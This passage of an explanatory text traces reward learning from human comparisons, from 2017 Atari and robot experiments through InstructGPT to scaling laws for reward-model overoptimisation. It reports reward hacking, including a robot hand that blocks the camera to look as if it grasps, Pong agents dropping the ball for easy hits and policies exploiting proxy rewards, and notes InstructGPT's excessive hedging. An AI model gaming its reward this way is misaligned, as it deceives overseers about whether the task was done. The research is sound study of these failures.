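The Atari results were more uneven. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 of the program's answers worked nearly as well as training on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the learner improved a great deal but never matched the results of training on the true score. With human judges, it failed to clear the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between human and automatic judges mean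 little.

The backflip best shows the method's appeal, because nobody had a reward function for it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. DeepMind (2017) announced that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough, even for new behaviours such as backflips. But the researchers judged the backflip clips, so that experiment does not show that a non-expert could have taught the backflip.

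Comparisons had become cheap enough to use at scale. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25.

It also helped to compare clips rather than single frames, which would have required many more answers for the same result on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave the network more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judges no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

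### When people stop judging

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The early clips showed only clumsy play, so the reward network learned only part of what makes play good. As the policy improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged.

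A reward network from a successful run has been trained on much better play, but Ibarz and colleagues found that it could also fail. They froze such networks and used each to train a new agent from scratch on the same game. This did not work significantly better than training the agent and network together in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the new agent found behaviours that the network wrongly scored highly.

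This is strong evidence against assuming that a learned reward will transfer, since the game was the same and only the agent was new. When people kept judging throughout training, they could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation of this kind.

Continued judging does not help if the judges cannot see the problem. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved the problem for this task. Soares had warned that an outcome can look good without being good. The robot tasks had a milder version of this problem. Their original rewards penalised large forces at the joints, but forces are invisible in a video, so Christiano and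 colleagues removed that penalty from the true reward.

### What comparisons can determine

Comparisons can still reveal information about a reward that behaviour does not. In heavy traffic, the driver behind the truck stays in her lane whether a collision is worth −20 or −150 to her. Suppose she compares two simulated clips of 50 steps. In one, the car stays behind the truck throughout, for a total reward of 50. In the other, it spends 49 steps in the left lane and crashes on the last, for a total of 78 if the collision reward is −20 and −52 if it is −150. Her answer distinguishes the two rewards without a real crash.

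Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards can be told apart with unlimited data of each kind. If people follow the Boltzmann model exactly and compare pieces of behaviour of any length, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment.

Comparisons can reveal potential shaping, which IRL could not detect. In the two-state world, the true reward was 1 for any step that starts in B, while the shaped reward was 1.5 for staying in B and 6 for leaving. Someone comparing one step of each kind would pick each half the time under the true reward, but would pick leaving 99 per cent of the time under the shaped one.

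If people compare only complete, endless trajectories from a fixed starting point, shaping adds the same amount to each, and the ambiguity returns. Comparing short clips that start in different places avoids this.

Comparisons also help when a learned reward must work in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to C or D with equal probability. A reward of 0 for reaching C and 2 for reaching D produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for reaching either, because both average 1. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to C, the action earns 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, because of such cases, behaviour in one environment may leave the reward in another almost unconstrained, even if the observer knows the value of every action. A person who compares reaching C with reaching D can show which reward is right.

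As with demonstrations, a judge's mistakes help the learner if they follow a known pattern. A judge who never errs prefers a reward of 11 to one of 10 just as certainly as she prefers 100 to 10, so the learner may be unable to tell from her answers whether a gamble is worth taking.

The theorem therefore depends on the exact pattern of errors, which nobody has established for real judges. Christiano and colleagues did not believe in the pattern themselves, which is why they assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. The theorem also fixes the constant by allowing a comparison between one step and no step at all, but their clips were all the same length. Finally, the formula assumes that a judge adds up the reward inside the clip, but a judge who sees a crash in the last frame will probably think about what comes next. The contractors were told to judge only what they saw, but people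 do not always manage this.

### Adding demonstrations back

Ibarz and colleagues returned to demonstrations because comparisons leave a learner to explore by itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so a human judge mostly sees clips in which nothing useful happens. They also estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work.

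The agent first imitated an expert game tester, then trained on rewards from a network fitted to comparisons between clips. In some experiments, the researchers generated extra comparisons automatically by pairing the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration as better. They tested nine Atari games, using about 1,100 to 6,800 comparisons. A program with access to the game score answered most of them.

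The combination beat pure imitation in seven games. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. The average scores for five of the games, with the full set of automatic answers, show how much the benefit varied:

| Game | Expert | Agent trained on comparisons and demonstrations | Agent trained on game score and demonstrations |
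|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent surpassed its teacher in Pong and Enduro, whereas imitation cannot surpass a teacher by a wide margin. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached less than a tenth of the expert's score, but an agent with access to the real score did little better, so most of that gap comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm. The learned reward was also a problem in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, partly because the comparisons didn't capture how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies.

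Human judges did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes explain part of this in Montezuma's Revenge, but the judges also tried to guide the agent by marking it down for dying, which the game does not penalise, and it became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart.

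### Asking instead of watching

Replacing demonstrations with comparisons meant giving up almost all learning from observing people. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people watched the machine and answered questions about its behavior. The machine learned only from their answers, and someone had to keep giving them for as long as the policy was changing. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, still list learning from preferences as a separate problem from IRL, although both produce a learned reward.

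Christiano and colleagues described their method as a case of cooperative IRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences. This is a fair description of the setting, but in cooperative IRL the human has a reason to choose her actions for their effect on the learner. The contractors were not told to do this, and when Ibarz and colleagues' judges tried it, their attempts often did harm.

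Comparisons keep a person's clumsiness out of the data. A driver who brakes too late can watch two clips and prefer the one in which the car brakes in time, so the learner does not have to work out whether she meant to brake late. This partly separates people's mistakes from their values, but it replaces errors of action with errors of judgement, as the robot that only appeared to grasp shows.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the method can recover what a person privately wants, because the contractors who compared the behaviours were told what to prefer. For the one-legged robot, the instructions put moving to the right first and used height to break ties. The network therefore learned the researchers' goal from the contractors' answers. The scope was also no wider than before, since each new behaviour needed its own reward network and several hundred new comparisons.

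### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to learn from both answers and observation. They treated every kind of evidence as a choice c from a set of options C, and used a function ψ to turn each option into behaviour that a reward r can score:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all options c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Demonstrations and comparisons differ only in the set of options, and less obvious evidence fits the same formula:

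| Evidence | Options | Behaviour that the reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clips themselves |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectories themselves |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| The state of a room | Every state it could have been in | What people could have done to leave it that way |

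In the last row, the robot again learns partly from observation. If a carpet on the shortest path to a goal is spotless, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot can infer that it should do the same without having seen or asked anyone.

A robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each depends only on the reward. It can also choose which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later, which is the order in which Ibarz and colleagues had already used them. If a goal may be in any of eight places, one faultless demonstration can show which, while a comparison can rule out at most half of them. But once the same route is best under all the remaining possible rewards, another demonstration adds little, while comparing a well-chosen pair of clips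 can still distinguish between those rewards.

Inferring what people want from their choices depends on knowing which options they had, and this is the weak point. In a comparison, the researcher puts both options on the screen, but in a demonstration, the robot has to guess what else the person could have done. To learn from a clean carpet, it has to guess what people were able to do before it arrived, since the carpet may be clean only because the resident was away all week. Jeon and colleagues warned that if its model of the person is wrong, a robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

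## Reward models for language models, 2019 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues could check their results on most of the robot and Atari tasks against a true reward, but written text rarely has one. Nobody can write a rule that scores how well a paragraph summarizes an article, and the standard automatic measure, ROUGE, only counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote.

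A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. It is not built to write good summaries. If someone types a request, the model continues the text in whatever way resembles what it has read, which may mean adding more requests instead of an answer.

Between 2019 and 2022, three OpenAI projects trained language models using reward models learned from people's comparisons of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to continuing stories and summarising articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost any request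 a customer might type, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The projects differed in their details, but the later two followed the same four steps:

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The language model trains on demonstrations, which are good answers that people have written, until it tends to produce similar ones.
2. *Comparisons.* The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person says which is better.
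3. *Reward modelling.* A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model answers new prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the last three steps.

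The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, because it has to understand the text it scores. The researchers replace the last layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that gives a single number. The network reads the prompt x and the complete answer y, and only then outputs its score, r(x, y). For each comparison, training reduces the same loss as in 2017, with the score of a whole answer in place of a clip's total reward:

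loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one.

One post in Stiennon and colleagues' data comes from a 20-year-old who is cycling to the beach on his first date and wants tips. Suppose one summary includes all of this, another omits that it is his first date, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first summary. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the person does prefer it, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if they prefer the second.

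In the fourth step, the language model is the policy, π. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the one from step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the second term is known as the KL penalty.

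Take the better summary of the beach post and a string of words that the reward model happens to overrate. With invented probabilities and β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the sums are as follows:

| Output | Score | log π | log π_ref | Penalty | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 1.2 | −20 | −28 | 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Overrated string | 2.0 | −20 | −60 | 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 | 0.0 |

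The string has the higher score, but the reference model would almost never write it, so the summary earns the higher reward.

The penalty still allows the policy to move far from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues' largest policy ended with a divergence of 14, which made the average penalty 0.7. It typically gave its own summaries about 1.2 million (e^14) times the probability that the reference model gave them. For a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum length, that is equivalent to raising the probability of each token by about a third.

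Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model had learned to give sensible scores. In their story tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A model they trained without the penalty, using an automatic score for cheerful writing as the reward, produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

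They also noted that the policy with the highest penalised reward has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

This policy resembles Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi routes, except that the exponential multiplies the probability the answer already had. With β = 0.05, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Researchers cannot calculate this policy directly, because they would have to add up the scores of every possible answer, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning.

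### Cheerful stories and copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the story tasks, the model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Freelancers from the company Scale AI picked the best of four continuations, so they could compare more options for each excerpt they read. The loss for a choice among four has four exponentials in the denominator, instead of the two needed for a choice between two.

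For one task, raters were asked to look for the "most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters and the narrator. They were told to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For the other task, raters looked for vivid physical detail. They also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had labelled.

Raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original on 88 per cent of excerpts for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Training on 20,000 choices did no better. The researchers also trained a model on the scores of a classifier that recognises positive Amazon reviews, and raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 per cent of the time. The model trained on human choices learned fairly simple lessons. For example, the officer smiles in all three sample continuations of a scene at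 a police station.

Summaries were harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices each for Reddit posts and for news articles, and told raters that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. A summary was bad if it contained information that was not in the text. They then compared the trained model with three alternatives and recorded how often raters preferred the trained model's summary:

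| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on people's summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The trained model beat human writers by a wide margin but lost to a very simple programmed rule. This happened because the model had learned to copy. It took 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98 per cent of those in its news summaries, directly from the source. It was somewhat selective about what it copied. For example, it rarely began with a post's greeting, although the original model rarely did so either.

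Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for the model fine-tuned on people's summaries. But this does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not discourage copying, and a rater can work quickly by mainly checking for copied text.

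The agreement figures also showed a gap between raters and researchers. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two raters picked the same one 46 per cent of the time and two of the researchers did so 61 per cent of the time. A rater and a researcher agreed only 38 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

In a second failure, a code edit accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward the lowest scores. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. Because raters had given low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, regardless of the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting every rater halt a training run, like the cord that stops a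 Toyota production line.

Two years earlier, Carey had used a hypothetical sign error of this kind to argue for a separate off switch. In the real case, a more accurate reward model would have made the output worse, because it would have more reliably given its lowest scores to the text that raters disliked most.

### Better instructions and 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues set out to close the gap between what researchers wanted and what raters rewarded. They defined the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Ziegler and colleagues had updated the reward model continually during training, which helped with summaries but made quality control difficult. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent raters comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the answers.

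The researchers hired raters through the freelance platform Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. During training, the raters labelled practice examples. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could also ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough, and dismissed those who performed worst.

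Before seeing the post, a rater wrote down what she took each of the two summaries to mean, which exposed ambiguities she might have missed if she had read the post first. She then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. According to the instructions, a good summary captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, served the same purpose as the post, was concise and matched the post's style. Qualities earlier in this list carried more weight, but the instructions gave no fixed rules for trading one off against another.

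Raters made 64,832 comparisons. On one set, they agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only on the authors' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than both, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but raters still preferred its summaries about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length.

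These figures are good evidence that the method improved on its starting point, but weaker evidence that a model learns more from comparisons than from demonstrations. The demonstrations were whatever summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the comparisons took trained raters thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have meant paying the same people to spend as long writing good summaries, which they could not afford.

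The policy also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. It did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. The reward model also predicted raters' choices between news summaries 66.5 per cent of the time, close to the 66.9 per cent at which raters agreed with each other. These signs of transfer are encouraging, but Stiennon and colleagues did not use the reward model to train a new policy on news, which would have been a harder test of the kind the Atari rewards had failed.

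They also tested the larger reward model on edited summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the correct version 97.2 per cent of the time. When raters made small improvements to summaries, it preferred the improved version 82.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as a second group of people did. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, it chose the better version only 62.6 per cent of the time, against 76.4 per cent for people, so it had learned to overvalue length.

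### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to many. Their prompts came mainly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page. About 46 per cent were requests to generate text, such as a story about a bear that befriends a seal. Others were factual questions, requests for ideas or chat, and only 4 per cent were requests for a summary. Raters had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers seldom gave plain instructions to the existing model, GPT-3.

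About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. The researchers chose them partly for how well they recognised sensitive text and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. The contractors had to work out what each user meant, skip prompts that were too unclear, and consider whether an answer was true or might do harm. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, they prioritised helpfulness in the training data. In the final evaluations, however, raters prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers said they really cared about.

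The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. For each ranking prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs to learn from. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and shuffling all the pairs together made the model overfit, meaning it fit the training examples too closely to score new ones well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore processed all the pairs for a prompt at once.

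OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, but every reward model had 6 billion because training larger ones could be unstable. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of following instructions. Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

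Other measures improved by less. On tasks that called for answers based only on information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but no fewer when the prompt didn't ask for this. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more of it than GPT-3 did. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

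Training also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully repair this. Adding a third term to the objective, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, worked better, though some of the decline remained. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

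InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. It offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had contributed to this excessive hedging by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. They wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed a user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

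### Whose preferences

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues discussed whose preferences shaped their models. The contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, had the most direct influence. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, so the models also reflected the researchers' preferences and, through them, OpenAI's.

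Customers decided what the prompts were about. Some were building products for other people, whose interests could differ from their own. For example, a company may want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which the users may not want. The customers also did not represent everyone the models might affect. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees.

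Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned a model with a particular group of people for a particular purpose, and did not claim it was the right group. They thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences, and suggested building models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

The 40 screened contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who had neither produced training data nor taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the first group did. The models had therefore learned more than the habits of the original 40. In a further test, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6 per cent.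 But both groups came from the same labelling companies, so these results are weak evidence about the preferences of people with quite different backgrounds.

A single score represents disagreement poorly. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' hardest examples, a woman writes about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covers more of her worries but gets a detail wrong, while the other is accurate but misses the main point. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. A reward model that predicted this split exactly would score the first summary higher by log(4/3), or 0.29. It would give the same gap for a single, nearly indifferent rater who chose the first summary four times in seven.

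Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the gap. In the formula for the best policy, a difference of 0.29 multiplies the odds in favour of the first summary by more than 300 when β = 0.05. A policy that reached this optimum would hardly ever write the kind of summary that three of the seven raters preferred, unless the reference model had strongly favoured it. Ouyang and colleagues noted that one might want to give a minority more weight when the text particularly affects its members. This was difficult with their data because only one contractor had judged most of the comparisons.

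### What remained of the inverse problem

In most earlier IRL, an observer had to work out where each action led before inferring anything about the reward. Reward learning for language models did not require this step. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the model receives a prompt, gives a complete answer, and earns one reward, and the episode ends. The reward model's loss needs only the scores of two answers.

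One can still describe writing as a sequence of decisions. Sun and van der Schaar treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the only missing part of the Markov decision process is the reward. PPO has to divide credit for the final score among the tokens, but this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model that has already been learned.

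Comparisons of answers, like comparisons of clips, leave an added constant in the reward undetermined. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant, and a reward model's scores do not show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. This does not affect what the policy should write, because the policy cannot choose its prompts.

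A more important change is in what the reward describes. In IRL, the reward was meant to explain why someone acted a certain way. The young man who wrote about his date wanted advice, and perhaps reassurance, but nobody tried to infer this from his post. The reward model instead predicts which summary of the post a contractor following the researchers' instructions will choose.

A reward model is also not meant to explain the rater's own motives. If one applied IRL to Ziegler and colleagues' raters, the inferred reward might well include finishing quickly, since checking for copied sentences saves time. Their reward model could attribute a rater's choice only to the text, so it counted this time-saving habit as a merit of copied sentences. The earlier example of the driver raised the same problem of separating error from value.

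Demonstrations had once been the only evidence of what people wanted, but now they became a starting point. Ziegler and colleagues trained their main policies without using people's summaries as demonstrations. In later projects, demonstrations were used to train the model that reinforcement learning then improved, and they kept some influence through the KL penalty, which holds the policy near that model. Ouyang and colleagues also shifted the reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The policy did not have to match the demonstrations, and it earned more reward for responses that raters would prefer to them.

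### Many topics, one kind of judgement

InstructGPT's reward model covered a far wider range of subjects than earlier reward learning had attempted. Christiano and colleagues needed a new reward network for each robot behaviour, while a single InstructGPT reward model scored stories, translations, lists of ideas and answers about history. Some of what the policy learned also carried over to requests that were rare in training. It could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in French, though it sometimes replied in English.

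The reward measured something narrower than the human values Soares had hoped to cover. It scored a single piece of text as a contractor would judge it from the prompt, without knowing who had asked or what they would do with the answer. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. Such a reward can give a high score to a clear answer about changing careers without measuring whether the person should change careers.

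Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed reward modelling as a general way to build systems that do what their users intend, including on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. In their plan, called recursive reward modelling, people would train assistants on tasks they can judge, and the assistants would then help them judge harder ones. Ziegler and colleagues saw language as a necessary step towards such schemes, because people and machines would have to discuss complicated ideas.

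The three projects confirmed the more modest part of this expectation, that a reward learned from comparisons could guide large models on a wide variety of requests. They provided little evidence about the rest, because nearly everything the raters saw was short enough to read and simple enough to judge directly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people, but pointed to one project that came closer. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues had used human feedback to train models to summarise whole books, and a rater could not check such a summary unaided without reading the book.

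## What trained reward models turned out to measure

Reinforcement learning searches for the answers that a reward model scores highest, and these may be unlike anything the raters judged. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far this search can go before the score becomes useless.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained a series of policies against an early version of its reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries that scored higher were worse. One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the largest policy in the paper's main results.

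Overoptimisation means raising a learned reward so far that true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When Stiennon and colleagues chose summaries by their score on ROUGE, an older automatic measure, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, but only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with feedback. The reward models still matched raters' preferences 62 per cent of the time on the latter summaries.

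### A model in place of the raters

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this "gold" model's score as an answer's true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

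They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy further, but it also moves the distribution of answers away from the original, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

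Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies, and let the initial gold score be zero. The gold scores then followed two formulas, each with its own α and β:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

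In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score rises at first, and β determines how quickly further optimisation cancels the gain. The slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at βd when d = exp(α/β − 1).

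Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score rose further before it fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same labels made no difference to the gold score, while four times as many labels raised it substantially.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues suggested a different cause for each coefficient. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise both following Gaussian distributions of the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average is then typically only 1 better than average, because half its advantage is noise. The proxy overstates every gain, but a higher score still means a better answer. Such noise therefore affects α and can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but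 it can't explain why the gold score falls.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall, and so most of β, to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may give higher scores for length without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

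This is a failure of transfer, like the one Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen Atari reward models, although here the prompts and the gold standard stay the same.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Reassuringly, it did not exploit the proxy more, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, this compares only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might break down for systems that could actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

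The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment measures how well one model copies another under optimization pressure. It leaves out the gap between the answer a real rater picks and what the rater actually wants, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues called this omission the main limitation of their work.

### How far to optimise

The simplest response to overoptimisation is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality, because it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. They cautioned that this result might depend on the training settings.

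A designer still has to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related the best stopping point to the amount of comparison data. In their model, the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average gain over the initial policy can be no more than

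σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Nothing is known about the rest, so the learner can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the best of N Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average.

If every answer were relevant (p = 1), the gain could be at most 4.45σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.94σ with 100,000. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 11 per cent, and it justifies a KL limit of only about 12 instead of 10.

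Real reward models can generalise to answers nobody has compared, which this simple model largely leaves out. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula's shape on language models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The predicted relationship accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gains, and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. But the labels came from a model, which is also the main limitation of Gao and colleagues' work.

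### Fresh labels and several reward models

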